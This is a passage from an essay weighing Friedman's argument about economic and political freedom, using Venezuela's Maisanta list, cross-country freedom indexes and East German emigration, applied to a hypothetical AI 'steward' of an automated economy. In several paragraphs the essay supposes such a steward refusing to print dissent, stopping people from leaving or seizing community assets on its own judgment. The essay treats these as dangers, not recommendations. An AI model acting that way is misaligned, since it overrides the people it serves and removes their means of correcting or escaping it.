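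Another reply to Friedman is that freedom under any system depends on what the rulers want. A reader of Henderson's post on Econlib gave the example of eastern Europe just after the fall of Communism, when for some months the state still owned nearly everything but people could say and publish what they liked. He concluded that only the will of the rulers matters. The example refutes the claim that state ownership always silences people, but it lasted a short time, in countries whose governments had just lost confidence and were preparing to sell the factories. Friedman was asking whether dissent would have survived twenty years of state ownership under rulers who had regained their confidence.

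### The Maisanta list

Economists could measure what Venezuela's government did, whereas Friedman's socialist state was imaginary and Hollywood's blacklist was an open secret. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Venezuelan case began. Hugo Chávez, elected president in 1998, brought in a constitution that let citizens petition for a vote to remove an official. Between late 2002 and the end of 2003 his opponents organised three petitions, and more than 4.7 million people signed at least one. The Supreme Court and the Electoral Council blocked the first two. The third led to a recall vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with over 59 per cent.

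Luis Tascón, a legislator who supported Chávez, used his website to publish the names of people who had signed against the president. He said that citizens could then check whether the opposition had forged their signatures. In October 2003 Chávez said on national television that whoever signed against him would have "their name... registered for history", along with their identity number and fingerprint. A billboard in Caracas read, "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not."

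In the spring of 2004 somebody turned the list for the third petition into an easy-to-use computer program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. An official who typed in an identity number could see the person's name, birth date and address, and whether they had signed. The program also showed whether the person took part in several government social programmes, so its makers must have joined the voters' list to records of who received help. After the recall vote the program spread through the public sector.

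Stories of people losing their jobs followed, but they cannot show how common this was. Hsieh and colleagues obtained the program and matched it to Venezuela's national household survey, which records jobs and earnings but not political views or names. They matched people by place of residence, date of birth and sex, which they inferred from first names because Maisanta did not list it. They could match about two-thirds of the adults in the survey. They compared signers with non-signers from 1997 to 2006.

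Before the petitions, signers earned about 9.5 per cent more than non-signers. The gap stayed roughly constant until 2004, then shrank in 2005. In the journal version, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011) estimate the loss at 5 per cent of earnings and 1.3 percentage points of employment. The working paper reports the same fall in earnings and a 1.5-point fall in employment. It also reports that people who signed the third petition, whose names were in the program, lost roughly 8 or 9 per cent of earnings, while those who signed only the earlier petitions had no detectable loss. Signers became about a tenth less likely to hold public-sector jobs and more likely to work informally, where pay is usually worse and jobs less secure.

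| Group, 2005–06 compared with 1997–2002 | Change found in the working paper |
|---|---|
| Earnings, signers of any petition | about −5% |
| Earnings, signers of the third petition | about −8% to −9% |
| Earnings, signers of the first two only | no detectable loss |
| Employment, signers of any petition | −1.5 percentage points |
| Public-sector employment, signers of any petition | −1.7 percentage points |
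| Informal employment, signers of any petition | +2.8 percentage points |

Signers were not a random group, so something else might have harmed them in 2005. They were better educated than non-signers and more likely to live in Caracas, and a government that favoured the poor could have hurt such people without any list. But Hsieh and colleagues found that earnings did not fall for non-signers with the same schooling or in the same kinds of work, and that non-signers did slightly better in industries where signers were common. In 2008 they also surveyed 1,248 people. Among those who had changed jobs between 2002 and 2007, about 10 per cent said politics had played a part, and among those who gave a layoff as the reason, 24 per cent said their employer had dismissed them for their opinions.

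The published abstract says that the government "allegedly" used the list to punish people, and the data can't show that an official consulted the program and then fired someone. They also can't distinguish a dismissal from a resignation in disgust, or a minister's order from a private firm's wish to stay on good terms with ministers. In addition, informal work among signers had already risen by about 2 points in 2003 and 2004, before the program had spread. This may have been early retaliation, since Tascón's lists were online by then, but the general strike and political turmoil of those years could have had the same effect. I still think the main result is strong, because the loss falls on the people named in the program and appears just when officials got hold of it.

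The working paper also estimates what the country lost by moving people into worse jobs. If workers and employers share equally the gain from a good match, the total loss is twice the fall in wages. Doubling the signers' 5 per cent fall in wages and multiplying by the third of adults who had signed gives about 3.4 per cent of GDP. Hsieh and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it assumes that signers earned less because they produced less. If some employers paid them less for the same work, the country lost less. An efficient steward would avoid this loss in any case, because an automated economy does not depend on putting people in the right jobs.

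Both the severity and the limits of the loss matter to Friedman's argument. Five per cent is a real punishment for signing a lawful petition, and the average conceals people who lost everything. But most signers kept working, and many of those who lost government jobs seem to have found others, if worse ones. Venezuela still had private firms and a large informal economy that no ministry ran, so the government could lower its opponents' incomes but could not ruin most of them. The study cannot measure how many people saw the billboard and decided not to sign.

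### Money from abroad and money from the state

If an independent income helps people to dissent, there ought to be more dissent where people have money that the government doesn't control. Remittances, the money that migrants send home, come close to a test of this. Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright (2018), in *Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships*, found more anti-government protest in non-democracies that received more remittances. In surveys from eight African non-democracies, people who received remittances were also more likely to protest. This link appeared in areas that leaned towards the opposition but not in areas loyal to the government, which fits the idea that money lets people act on views they already hold. The money may not be the only cause, though, since migrants also send home news of how other countries work.

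Income from the state seems to have the opposite effect. *Economic dependence on the state and pro-authority attitudes* (Gervasoni, 2023) used surveys of about 29,000 people in 18 Latin American countries. It combined eleven questions, such as how much people trusted the president and congress and how satisfied they were with schools and roads, into a scale from 0 (most critical of authority) to 1 (most favourable). The average was 0.42. People who lived on public salaries, welfare or cash transfers scored higher than otherwise similar people, and so did pensioners, though less clearly. People who received remittances scored lower.

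Each difference was small, between about 0.01 and 0.03 for the different kinds of state income, but together they add up. Gervasoni compares a public employee whose household also gets welfare and cash transfers with a self-employed person who gets none of these but receives money from abroad. The public employee scores nearly 0.1 higher, about half a standard deviation. He also found that the effect depended on how democratic a country was, how effective its government was and how free its economy was, all of which limit rulers' discretion over public money. He cites the political scientist Bryn Rosenfeld among those who argue that the middle class, which scholars often expect to favour democracy, backs authoritarian rulers when its income comes from the state's budget.

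These are surveys, so they cannot prove that the money changed anybody's mind, and Gervasoni did not test why it might. Recipients may be grateful, or they may think it prudent to stay on good terms with whoever pays them. The reason matters a great deal for a benevolent steward. Prudence ought to fade as people see that critics come to no harm, but gratitude might well grow, because the steward would give people more than any Latin American government does. Being grateful for a good service isn't servility, and a critic of the steward has no right to expect a discontented public. But a population that owed the steward everything might be slow to notice when the steward had begun to go wrong, and no relatives abroad would be sending money from outside the system.

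### A steward that never retaliates

If the steward never punishes anyone for an opinion, no one types in an identity number and turns an applicant away, and the harm that Hsieh and colleagues measured doesn't occur. That would be a great improvement on both Chávez and the studio heads.

A benevolent steward might still deny a dissenter the paper for his pamphlet. If it allocates by its own estimate of people's good, it has to estimate the good of each pamphlet, and some will look like a waste. A pamphlet that calls for abolishing the steward may look worse than that. The steward could sincerely expect its abolition to leave people poorer, and decline to print the pamphlet for their sake, with no thought of punishing the writer. Friedman remarked that what one man regards as good another may regard as harm. The arithmetic of the twenty funders applies unchanged to such refusals, because it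 doesn't depend on why a funder refused.

The steward could imitate a market here too, selling paper, printing and halls to anyone who pays, without asking how they will be used. Under this rule, Trumbo could have written what he liked and lived on his allowance, and Friedman's campaigner for capitalism could buy paper from the state mill as easily as from a private one. If the steward kept to the rule, dissenters might do better than they have in any actual market, where people without money have always struggled to be heard.

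The steward could also avoid learning who the dissenters are. Governments adopted the secret ballot to protect voters from landlords and employers as well as ministers, and it works without voters having to trust any of them. The steward could accept anonymous tokens as payment for printing. Otherwise, its ordinary records would be much more complete than Maisanta. They would include who had ordered which book and booked which hall, along with everyone's address and benefits. Trumbo got by for years because buyers could pretend not to know him, but a false name would not deceive a steward with these records.

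The steward could still undo any of these arrangements, and on the republican view that is domination even if it never does. Friedman's worry was more practical. He wrote that even if men of good will hold a power at first, it "will both attract and form men of a different stamp". Holding power might not corrupt an AI with fixed aims, but that power would still attract such people. Anyone who could rewrite the steward's aims would control every livelihood in the country, which is more power than any ministry has, and would inherit the steward's reputation for kindness.

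Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that control of the steward passes to somebody who would punish critics. Over fifty years, the chance of this happening at least once is about 39 per cent. If twenty separate funders each ran the same risk and never recovered from it, the chance that all of them had turned hostile after fifty years would be about one in a hundred million. Real funders are never so independent. One committee frightened all the Hollywood studios in the same autumn, so the second figure makes a market with many funders look much safer than it is. The 1 per cent is also invented, and someone who trusts the safeguards around the AI could put it far lower. But they would be relying on those safeguards and the people who maintain them, because the steward's good record so far is little evidence of who will control it later.

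Putting some paper mills, presses and savings beyond the steward's reach would lower the risk more reliably than any promise. The steward would then no longer allocate nearly everything, and it isn't clear how much control its defenders would have to give up. In Venezuela, the people on the list suffered for having signed even though more than four workers in five had jobs outside the public sector before the petitions.

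## Economic and political freedom in the country data

Friedman's claim concerned governments that control far more of the economy than Venezuela's did. In *Capitalism and Freedom* he wrote, "I know of no example in time or place" of a politically free society that did not organise most of its economy through something like a free market. He did not think a market was enough to make a society politically free. Fascist Italy and tsarist Russia had economies based mainly on private business, and neither was politically free. The Brussels think tank Bruegel, in *Are economic and political freedoms interrelated?* (2018), points out that most market economies of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had governments we would now call undemocratic or only partly democratic.

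Economists can test the claim by grouping countries according to whether they are politically free and whether they are economically free. Denmark is both, North Korea is neither, and Singapore has economic freedom without much political freedom. If Friedman was right, no country should have political freedom without economic freedom. Economists call this the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis.

### A number for economic freedom

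The best-known measure of economic freedom grew out of a heated argument about Friedman's sentence. Gwartney and Lawson, in *What Have We Learned from the Measurement of Economic Freedom?*, recount how Michael Walker of the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, quoted the sentence at a 1984 meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, the association of liberal thinkers that Hayek founded. After the argument, Walker persuaded Milton and Rose Friedman to co-host a conference, and several more conferences led to the index *Economic Freedom of the World*. Friedman told the participants that social scientists at Chicago used to say, "If you can't measure it, measure it anyway." He and Rose also insisted on objective data, so that people who disagreed with them could still use the index.

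The index began with 17 components, such as government spending as a share of national income. Figures like these leave out the quality of the courts and much of the burden of regulation, so the compilers later added components based on surveys. By the early 2000s they were scoring 123 countries on 38 components in five areas: the size of government, the legal system and property rights, sound money, trade with foreigners, and regulation. Each area gets a score from 0 to 10, and the overall score is the average of the five.

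*Economic Freedom of the World 2025* (Gwartney, Lawson and colleagues 2025) continues the series, and two of its compilers, Robert Lawson and Ryan Murphy, have also tested the hypothesis. Their results should be read with some care, because people who favour markets decide what the index counts as freedom. Taxes that pay for a public health service lower a country's score, although a patient without money might think the service made her freer. But the compilers' findings do not always support Friedman, and Murphy's recent results mostly go against him.

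Most researchers measure political freedom with ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free).

### The cell that should be empty

*Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom* (Lawson and Clark, 2010) covers up to 123 countries as far back as 1970. Lawson and Clark found relatively few cases of high political freedom without relatively high economic freedom, and fewer over time, and concluded that the hypothesis holds up fairly well. But almost every country has some markets, so the number of exceptions depends on where a researcher sets the threshold for low economic freedom.

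Kapás and Czeglédi found more exceptions in *Political and Economic Freedom, and the Social Orders*, which statistically grouped 130 countries with similar scores from 1970 to 2005. India was politically but not economically free for the whole period. Ecuador, Turkey, Senegal and Argentina were in the same group for most of it, and Sweden, Iceland and Italy were briefly. Poland and Hungary joined the group for a time after communism, because they held free elections before they had built market economies. Altogether, 70 countries spent at least one five-year period in this group, which should be empty if political freedom requires economic freedom, compared with 66 in the group with both freedoms.

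India is the most instructive exception. After independence its governments drew up five-year plans, kept much of heavy industry in state hands and required private firms to get a licence before expanding. Farms and most shops stayed private, so India was far from having a single economic steward. But the government rationed newsprint, and in 1972 it limited newspapers to ten pages, a limit the Supreme Court later struck down. When Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in 1975, officials cut off the electricity to newspaper presses in Delhi. Voters removed her in 1977. Friedman was right to worry about who supplies the paper, but in India a court and an election limited what the government could do.

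Kapás and Czeglédi don't think these exceptions sink the hypothesis, but they weaken it. They borrow a theory from the economic historian Douglass North and his co-authors, who distinguish societies where an elite decides who may found a business or a party from societies where anyone may. Kapás and Czeglédi argue that in open societies economic freedom keeps political freedom stable once people have it, and need not have brought it about. Their four groups behaved very differently over time:

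| Group | Average economic freedom (10 is best) | Average political freedom (1 is best) | Still in the group five years later | Estimated share still there after 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both freedoms | 7.12 | 1.35 | 94.5% | 78% |
| Political freedom only | 5.37 | 2.57 | 59.8% | 4% |
| Economic freedom only | 6.23 | 4.60 | 67.8% | 2% |
| Neither | 4.62 | 5.73 | 67.5% | 8% |

Countries with political but not economic freedom moved into one of the unfree groups in about 17 per cent of five-year periods. Countries with both freedoms did so in less than 1 per cent, and the only case was Hong Kong. Part of this difference arises because countries with both freedoms started with nearly perfect political scores, so a small decline left them in the same group. A similar decline could move a country with only political freedom into an unfree group.

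The evidence that markets bring about democracy is weaker. Economically free autocracies moved into one of the two politically free groups in about 23 per cent of five-year periods, compared with 11 per cent for countries with neither freedom. But the economically free autocracies were less repressive to begin with, so they needed to change less to become politically free.

Kapás and Czeglédi also estimated how much economic freedom protects political freedom. Among countries with both, each extra point on the economic index went with about a 6 percentage point lower chance of losing some political freedom over the next five years. The estimate is only weakly significant, and they used the same data to identify the open societies and to test the claim about them. When they identified the open societies with a separate index of institutions, the estimates were similar, at 5 to 8 points. In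 one version of this test, economic freedom also went with a slightly lower chance of gaining political freedom in the less open countries. They count that as support for the idea that markets bring democracy, but to me it seems like evidence against it.

### Which freedom changes first

Economists have often used a test devised by Clive Granger to find out whether economic freedom leads to political freedom or the reverse. They say that economic freedom "Granger-causes" democracy if past values of economic freedom improve forecasts of democracy beyond what democracy's own past values provide. A falling barometer also Granger-causes storms, so passing the test doesn't show that economic freedom causes democracy.

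The older results conflict. Kapás and Czeglédi describe a study of 78 countries from 1971 to 1995 in which Farr, Lord and Wolfenbarger found that higher income led to more political freedom but higher economic freedom did not. In another study they review, Thies found that political freedom led to economic freedom, with only weak evidence of the reverse.

Bjørnskov (2018), in *The Hayek–Friedman Hypothesis on the Press*, got a more favourable result by concentrating on press freedom. He combined Freedom House's press ratings for 1993 to 2011 with a rival economic index from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Improvements in economic freedom tended to precede improvements in press freedom, and more open markets accounted for most of the link. This fits Friedman's argument about the paper mill, since a newspaper that can import paper or attract a foreign investor depends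 less on its own government. But a government that is liberalising generally might free trade first and the press soon after, without the one causing the other.

Recent work gives the hypothesis less support. *How Are Institutions Related?* (2010), a chapter in the Fraser index's annual report, presented evidence that changes to a country's institutions mostly last, and that when two institutions are linked, a change to one lasts only if the other changes too. In *Freedom from unit roots?*, O'Reilly and Murphy (2025) retested a similar finding about democracy and economic freedom with more years of data, newer tests and a broader measure of democracy, and it did not hold for the full set of countries. In *Sequencing institutional development*, Murphy and O'Reilly (2026) examined 99 countries from 1975 to 2020 and found that neither economic freedom nor state capacity (a government's ability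 to collect taxes and carry out its policies) Granger-caused democracy, but that state capacity did Granger-cause economic freedom.

These results are evidence against the claim that markets bring democracy, but they barely test Friedman's claim that democracy requires markets. His claim was about economies without markets, and nearly all the variation in economic freedom is among economies that keep markets of some kind.

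In *Neoliberalism and Globalization Are Not Undermining Democracy*, Branilović and Rutar (2025) examined the worry that free-market reforms had damaged democracy. They followed more than 140 countries from 1980 to 2022 and found that when a country's economic freedom rose, its scores on five measures of democracy tended to rise too. Between 2011 and 2022, when democracy was declining in much of the world, they found no significant link between economic freedom and Freedom House's scores. In a summary for the libertarian Cato Institute, they caution that their findings are mainly associations, and that economic freedom and democracy probably influence each other.

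### What the scores mix together

Some of the correlation arises because the indexes measure some of the same things. Countries with impartial courts score higher on both the Fraser index and Freedom House's civil liberties ratings, which also cover whether people can own property and start businesses. Branilović and Rutar found that the legal system and property rights were among the parts of the Fraser index most closely linked to democracy. A country that stops its politicians from pressuring judges can score higher on both measures without any change in who owns the factories.

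Income is another likely reason why economic and political freedom go together. Gwartney and Lawson found that average economic freedom from 1980 to 2000 accounted for 63 per cent of the differences in income per head among 99 countries in 2000, and rich countries are more often democratic (the oil states, such as Kuwait, are the main exceptions). Economists still dispute whether growing richer makes a country democratic. Friedman's defenders could say that it does, and that markets lead to political freedom by making countries richer. But if so, an economic steward that made everyone rich might have the same effect without a market, and the correlation between the two freedoms would not be a reason to oppose it.

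Averaging also lets large welfare states score as economically free. A country that gets 4 for the size of its government and 8.5 in each of the other four areas scores 7.6 overall, which is above the average for Kapás and Czeglédi's group with both freedoms. High taxes are therefore compatible with the hypothesis as economists test it. The overall score is also a poor way to judge a steward, because high scores for sound money and free trade can offset a good deal of state ownership.

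Saravia (2015), in *Political Regime Stability and Economic Freedom*, found that democracies scored more than a point higher on the index than autocracies on average until 1990, but that the gap then shrank to less than 0.4. Governments of both kinds raised their scores more the longer their regime had lasted. His explanation is that rulers who expect to stay in power have more reason to build an economy whose benefits come later.

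Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith (2024), in *You have nothing to lose but your chains?*, come closest to the case of a steward because they tested state ownership itself. Like Caldwell, they think Hayek's claim concerned state ownership, and they contrast it with Friedman's broader claim about economic freedom. They used data on state ownership and political civil liberties from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that relies heavily on expert ratings. The only countries that combined extensive state ownership with civil liberties, such as Belarus and Ukraine, did so temporarily, during their transitions.

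### Planners and one-party states

Even this result doesn't show whether planning leads to dictatorship or dictators prefer planning. Every country that planned its whole economy did so under a one-party state, and the party usually took power before it nationalised industry. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a fully planned economy under a government that voters could dismiss, and as Caldwell noted, no country has voted for such an economy. Chile moved partway towards full planning after 1970, when its elected president, Salvador Allende, nationalised the copper mines and most of the banks. His opponents ended the experiment with a military coup in 1973, before its outcome was clear.

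There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be, because Soviet power put much of eastern Europe under communist rule. Local communists won power largely by themselves in perhaps six countries: Russia, Yugoslavia, Albania, China, Vietnam and Cuba. If 39 per cent of planned economies stayed politically free, the chance that none of the six would have stayed free is about 5 per cent (0.61^6), so the record can't firmly rule out even a fairly high rate of success. All six were also run by revolutionary parties, which makes them an odd sample for predicting what an elected government would do.

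The indexes cover the most fully planned economies poorly. Kapás and Czeglédi had no separate economic score for East Germany, and Alvarez et al. (2024) point out that Heritage scores Cuba and North Korea although key indicators are missing. Most of the statistical estimates therefore describe differences among economies that have markets, and applying them to an economy run by one planner extrapolates far beyond the data.

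Individual countries' histories are more helpful on how private wealth protects democracy. *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?* (Sinanoglu, Way and Levitsky, 2025) describes how Mexican firms supported an opposition party for two decades before it won the presidency in 2000, and how Ukrainian businesses paid for protesters' tents and heaters in 2004. In Russia, after the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky funded opposition parties, Vladimir Putin had him jailed, and other business leaders did almost nothing. Sinanoglu and colleagues admit that big business backed dictators in Germany in the 1930s and in Latin America during the Cold War. They also think that protecting property helps democracy only up to a point, and that democracy does not require extreme deregulation.

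Part of this account depends on rulers being ambitious. Khodorkovsky went to prison because a president wanted to keep power. In a passage quoted by the free-market foundation FEE, the political scientist Robert Dahl described a centrally planned economy as an open invitation to leaders to use its resources to entrench themselves.

The Mexican opposition would have needed money whatever the government's motives, and so would a party that wanted to abolish a steward, even one without ambition. Germany gives its political parties public funds under a formula based partly on their votes, and the courts can enforce that formula against the government. A steward could fund its opponents in the same way if someone else could enforce the formula against it. No planner in the historical record was an AI or worked under such a rule.

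## East Germany and the freedom to leave

The country data barely cover East Germany, but we know fairly well how many people left it. Between the founding of the state in 1949 and August 1961, West German officials registered about 2.7 million arrivals from a country that had started with fewer than 19 million people. A few hundred thousand moved the other way. East German planners had counted on the labor of those who left, and eventually they closed the border. An AI steward whose economy ran on machine labor would not have that motive, but the people under it might have nowhere else to go.

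### A plan that needed its doctors

About half of those who left were under 25. Those who left between 1954 and 1961 included some 3,400 doctors, 17,000 engineers and technicians, and nearly as many schoolteachers. The state had paid for their training, and West German employers got the benefit. If a surgeon assigned under the plan to a hospital in Cottbus left through Berlin, her patients had to wait until the state could train or move a replacement.

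East Germany had sealed its border with West Germany in 1952, but the wartime Allies still shared control of Berlin, and anyone who reached East Berlin could take the city railway to West Berlin. At first the departures led to concessions. In June 1953 the Soviet leadership, which counted 447,000 departures since the start of 1951, told the East German communists to stop forcing farmers into collectives and to produce more consumer goods. The communists later resumed collectivisation and completed it in 1960, and departures rose again.

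In January 1961 the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that people left mainly because of West Germany's boom, which every East German could see. He said that competing with it forced his government to raise consumption at the expense of renewing its factories. In effect, he was complaining that the open border made him treat people better than he had planned to. In July about 30,000 people left. On the night of 12 August, with Khrushchev's agreement, police and soldiers closed the crossings, and the government then built the Berlin Wall. It told the public that the Wall was there to keep fascists out. At least 140 people died at the Wall.

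A kinder planner would also have wanted to keep the surgeon, since her patients needed her. But governments that need people don't always lock them in. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) compares East Germany with Ireland, where about 15 in every thousand people emigrated each year in the late 1950s, mostly to Britain. Irish politicians responded in 1958 with a plan to attract industry. Emigration fell in the 1960s, although Hirschman thought a weaker British economy might be part of the reason. Unlike Ulbricht, Irish ministers also had to face competitive elections.

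### Leaving and protesting in 1989

Albert Hirschman, the economist who introduced the terms exit and voice in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), thought that exit often weakened voice, because the people most likely to complain were also likely to leave. East Germany fitted this pattern for decades. Even after the Wall went up, at least 10,000 people a year reached West Germany, some with permission and some without, and the government encouraged troublesome critics to go. Those who stayed protested less than Poles or Hungarians. They also had other reasons to keep quiet, since Soviet troops had crushed an uprising in 1953 and East Germany had no independent institution as strong as Poland's Catholic Church.

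In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. Their departure seemed to set off protest rather than reduce it. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann describes demonstrations on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September, the largest of which drew more than 300,000 people on 6 November. The Wall opened three days later.

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) returns to his theory to explain this. Crowds in Leipzig chanted "We want out" and also "We're staying here". Activists told him that the second slogan could mean "we're staying although we don't like it" or "you won't get rid of us". Six Foot Turkey's *We want out/We're staying put* (2021), a blog post on the essay, describes the same people often shouting both slogans. But a September newspaper report that Hirschman cites described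 those who wanted to leave and those who wanted to reform the country marching separately.

*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) collects several explanations of how leaving could encourage protest. When the government failed to stop the departures, people may have concluded that it was weaker than they had thought. They may also have learned how many of their neighbours were unhappy, which was hard to find out without free newspapers. People attached to the country might otherwise have put up with the government quietly, but the loss of so many people gave them a reason to speak.

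Other things besides exit changed in 1989. The Soviet Union had let Poland and Hungary reform, so protest looked less dangerous than it had in 1953. Early in October the East German government stopped free travel to Czechoslovakia, the main way out still open, and on 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, far more than the week before. Hirschman's older idea, that people who can't leave are more likely to protest, explains that week rather well.

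### What a threat to leave is worth

Friedman made the argument that matters most for a steward. He wrote that if he disliked his town's schools or sewers he could move to another town, "and though few may take this step, the mere possibility acts as a check". Gehlbach's model shows why the possibility of leaving can act as a check even if nobody leaves. A ruler and the citizens divide a benefit of size 1. If the citizens leave, they get *c* and the ruler gets *r*. These add up to less than 1, so both sides can gain if the citizens stay. The ruler offers citizens who have not organised exactly *c*, just enough to keep them. Citizens who organise can bargain, and they split the gain from staying equally with the ruler, so they get (1 + *c* − *r*)/2.

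If leaving is worth 0.3 to the citizens and would leave the ruler with only 0.1, unorganised citizens get 0.3 and organised ones get 0.6. The other rows cover the cases where the ruler hardly needs the citizens and where leaving is worth nothing to them.

| Situation | Citizens get if unorganised | Citizens get if organised |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler needs people (*r* = 0.1), leaving is worth 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
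| Ruler needs people (*r* = 0.1), leaving is worth nothing | 0 | 0.45 |
| Ruler hardly needs people (*r* = 0.6), leaving is worth 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Ruler hardly needs people (*r* = 0.6), leaving is worth nothing | 0 | 0.20 |

A wall always makes citizens worse off, but it also increases what they gain by organising, which is a risk for the ruler who builds it. They gain much less by organising when the ruler hardly needs them. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) reach a harsher conclusion in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. In their model, a government gives way only to citizens who can credibly leave and whose loyalty it values more than what it took from them.

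Full automation would remove the most obvious reason for valuing that loyalty. The steward could let the surgeon leave, because a machine would do the operation. People would be freer than in Ulbricht's economy, but the steward would lose nothing when someone left, so a threat to leave would no longer put pressure on it.

Both models assume that the ruler wants what the citizens would lose. A benevolent steward wouldn't want it, and would treat them well without any threat. Exit would still protect them if the steward's aims turned out to be slightly wrong or if somebody took control of it, and exit would also give the steward information. Gehlbach points out that a ruler who shared the citizens' aims could ask them how it was doing, as Ed Koch did as mayor of New York. But grateful people may give polite answers, and leaving home takes more conviction than answering a question.

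A benevolent steward might also have reasons to stop people from leaving. It could expect a family that moved away from its hospitals to lose a child to a disease the steward could have cured. It could fear that a breakaway group with enough computers would build a dangerous AI. That fear might be justified, and any system that lets people leave would need to address it.

### Nowhere to go

East Germans were luckier than most emigrants because West Germany treated them as its own citizens and they already spoke the language. Most emigrants need another state to agree to admit them. If each country had its own steward, people could leave only if another country admitted them, and with a single steward for the whole world there would be no country outside its stewardship to move to.

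People would also lose a standard of comparison. Far Outliers (2023) reproduces an account of East Germans watching West German television at home, a "nightly emigration" that North Koreans have never had. A world steward could publish honest statistics about itself, but nobody could compare them with life under a different system.

People have sometimes imagined space as a way out. Spread Great Ideas' *Voice vs Exit* retells Peter Thiel's story that Elon Musk gave up on Mars as a political refuge after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his AI could follow Musk there. This second-hand story illustrates the problem but doesn't prove anything about Mars.

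### Exit inside the steward's economy

If nobody can leave the steward's territory, its designers could still try to build something like exit within it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick described one version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a society of many communities that people join and leave as they choose. One community might forbid private property and another might require daily prayer, as long as nobody had to stay. The steward could supply them all and let each run itself, which would do much to preserve different ways of life.

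Nozick expected communities to compete for members because each member contributed something that the others wanted. In an automated economy, a newcomer would bring company and perhaps a talent such as singing, but hardly any labour that the others needed. She could bring her ration, which would help, but the same steward would supply it wherever she moved.

Self-governing zones would go further, with their own laws and courts. Hong Kong shows how such an arrangement can fail. Britain and China agreed in 1984 that the city would keep its own legal system and freedoms for fifty years after China took it back in 1997. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law without putting it to Hong Kong's legislature. Britain called this a breach of the treaty. It could not enforce the treaty, but it offered visas, and well over 100,000 people moved to Britain. If a world steward broke its promise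 to a zone, no outside government would exist to offer visas.

The most substantial substitute for the freedom to leave is a guaranteed share of land, energy and computing power for each person, which the steward could not take back. The small bands that Hirschman discusses in his 1978 essay had something similar. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families could leave a chief who was too demanding or failed to find enough food, and join another band, because there was unoccupied land to live on. A few fields, a solar plant and a computer running its own AI might give a modern household similar independence, if the household could also get spare parts without asking the steward.

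It matters whether people could sell their shares. From 1887, the United States divided many Native American reservations into family plots and sold off much of the remaining land. Families then lost many plots through sales and unpaid taxes, and by 1934 Native American land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million. A ban on selling would prevent some such losses, but it would also stop a woman from trading unwanted fields for a boat. Letting people lease out their shares for a few years at a time seems a reasonable compromise.

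A ban on selling shares would not stop the steward itself from taking them. The US Supreme Court held in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that Congress could override its treaties with Native American nations. A benevolent steward would not have the greed for land that explains much of that history, but in a hard winter it might calculate that one community's solar plant could keep a thousand people warm elsewhere. Many people would want it to take the electricity. But if the steward decides when an emergency justifies this, the community keeps its share only as long as the steward allows.

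### Who would hold the steward to it

Someone other than the steward therefore has to enforce the guarantee. A court could rule on it, but the steward would control the court's electricity and the robots that carried out its judgments. The enforcers would need enough power supplies and machines of their own to resist the steward, and they might then become a second ruler. Dividing the job among several bodies, each able to block the steward but none able to command it, would reduce that danger but cause some deadlock. Physical possession of assets also helps, because the steward couldn't seize a solar plant from its owners unnoticed, whereas it could quietly cut an allowance by changing a number.

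Strong local independence can also trap people inside the communities it is meant to protect. Canada's Hutterites, a Christian group, own their farms in common. When one colony expelled men who had joined another church, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) that they had no claim to any of its property. They were free to leave, but without the wealth they had worked for. Giving every person a share that moves with them would fix this, but some communities last partly because leaving is hard, and a colony that depended on its members' shares might fall apart when a few left.

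Children have not chosen their community. Nozick thought that someone must make sure they learned about other ways of life, though he recognised that parents might object. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that girls in strict communities often had the least schooling and the fewest outside contacts, so those who might most need the right to leave were the least able to use it. Trustees could hold a child's share until she grew up, and every community could be required to admit outside teachers. But each safeguard lets someone inspect the community, and if the steward does this, the community is less independent of it. Human inspectors from several other communities would be better, though they would bring their own prejudices.

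### The cost of leaving a market

Defenders of the steward can reply that leaving a market economy is not easy either. The United Nations estimated that about 304 million people, under 4 per cent of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. Hirschman noted in 1978 that differences in income and wealth make moving much easier for some people than for others. He added that racial discrimination made this worse in the United States, where better-off people left the cities and poorer ones had to stay as the cities decayed. He also thought reform was harder because rich people can threaten to move their money abroad when a government plans to tax them, a threat they could not make under a world steward.

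Having many employers in a country does not help a worker who can reach only one. In Russia in the 1990s, workers often put up with months of unpaid wages without organising. Gehlbach links this to studies showing that the late payers were often the dominant employers in their towns and had little to fear from workers leaving. For those workers, a steward that paid a reliable income would have been an improvement.

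The reply is right that few people move, but Friedman's check doesn't need many movers. It works when a ruler has to offer everyone the same terms, because whatever keeps those few from leaving then benefits the rest too. A town can't easily give good sewers only to the families who are thinking of moving away. A steward that knew every household well could target most of what it supplied at particular households. If somebody with worse intentions gained control of it, they could satisfy the few who were able to leave and offer everyone else less.

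## Food aid or cash: who decides what people want

A steward that knew every household well could also decide that one of them needed rice more than shoes. Governments and aid agencies make similar decisions on a small scale when they choose whether to give poor people goods or money. Money respects consumer sovereignty because recipients choose what to buy, while a food parcel relies on modeled welfare, meaning someone else's estimate of what the household needs. Several governments have let researchers compare the two in randomized trials.

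### What a parcel is worth

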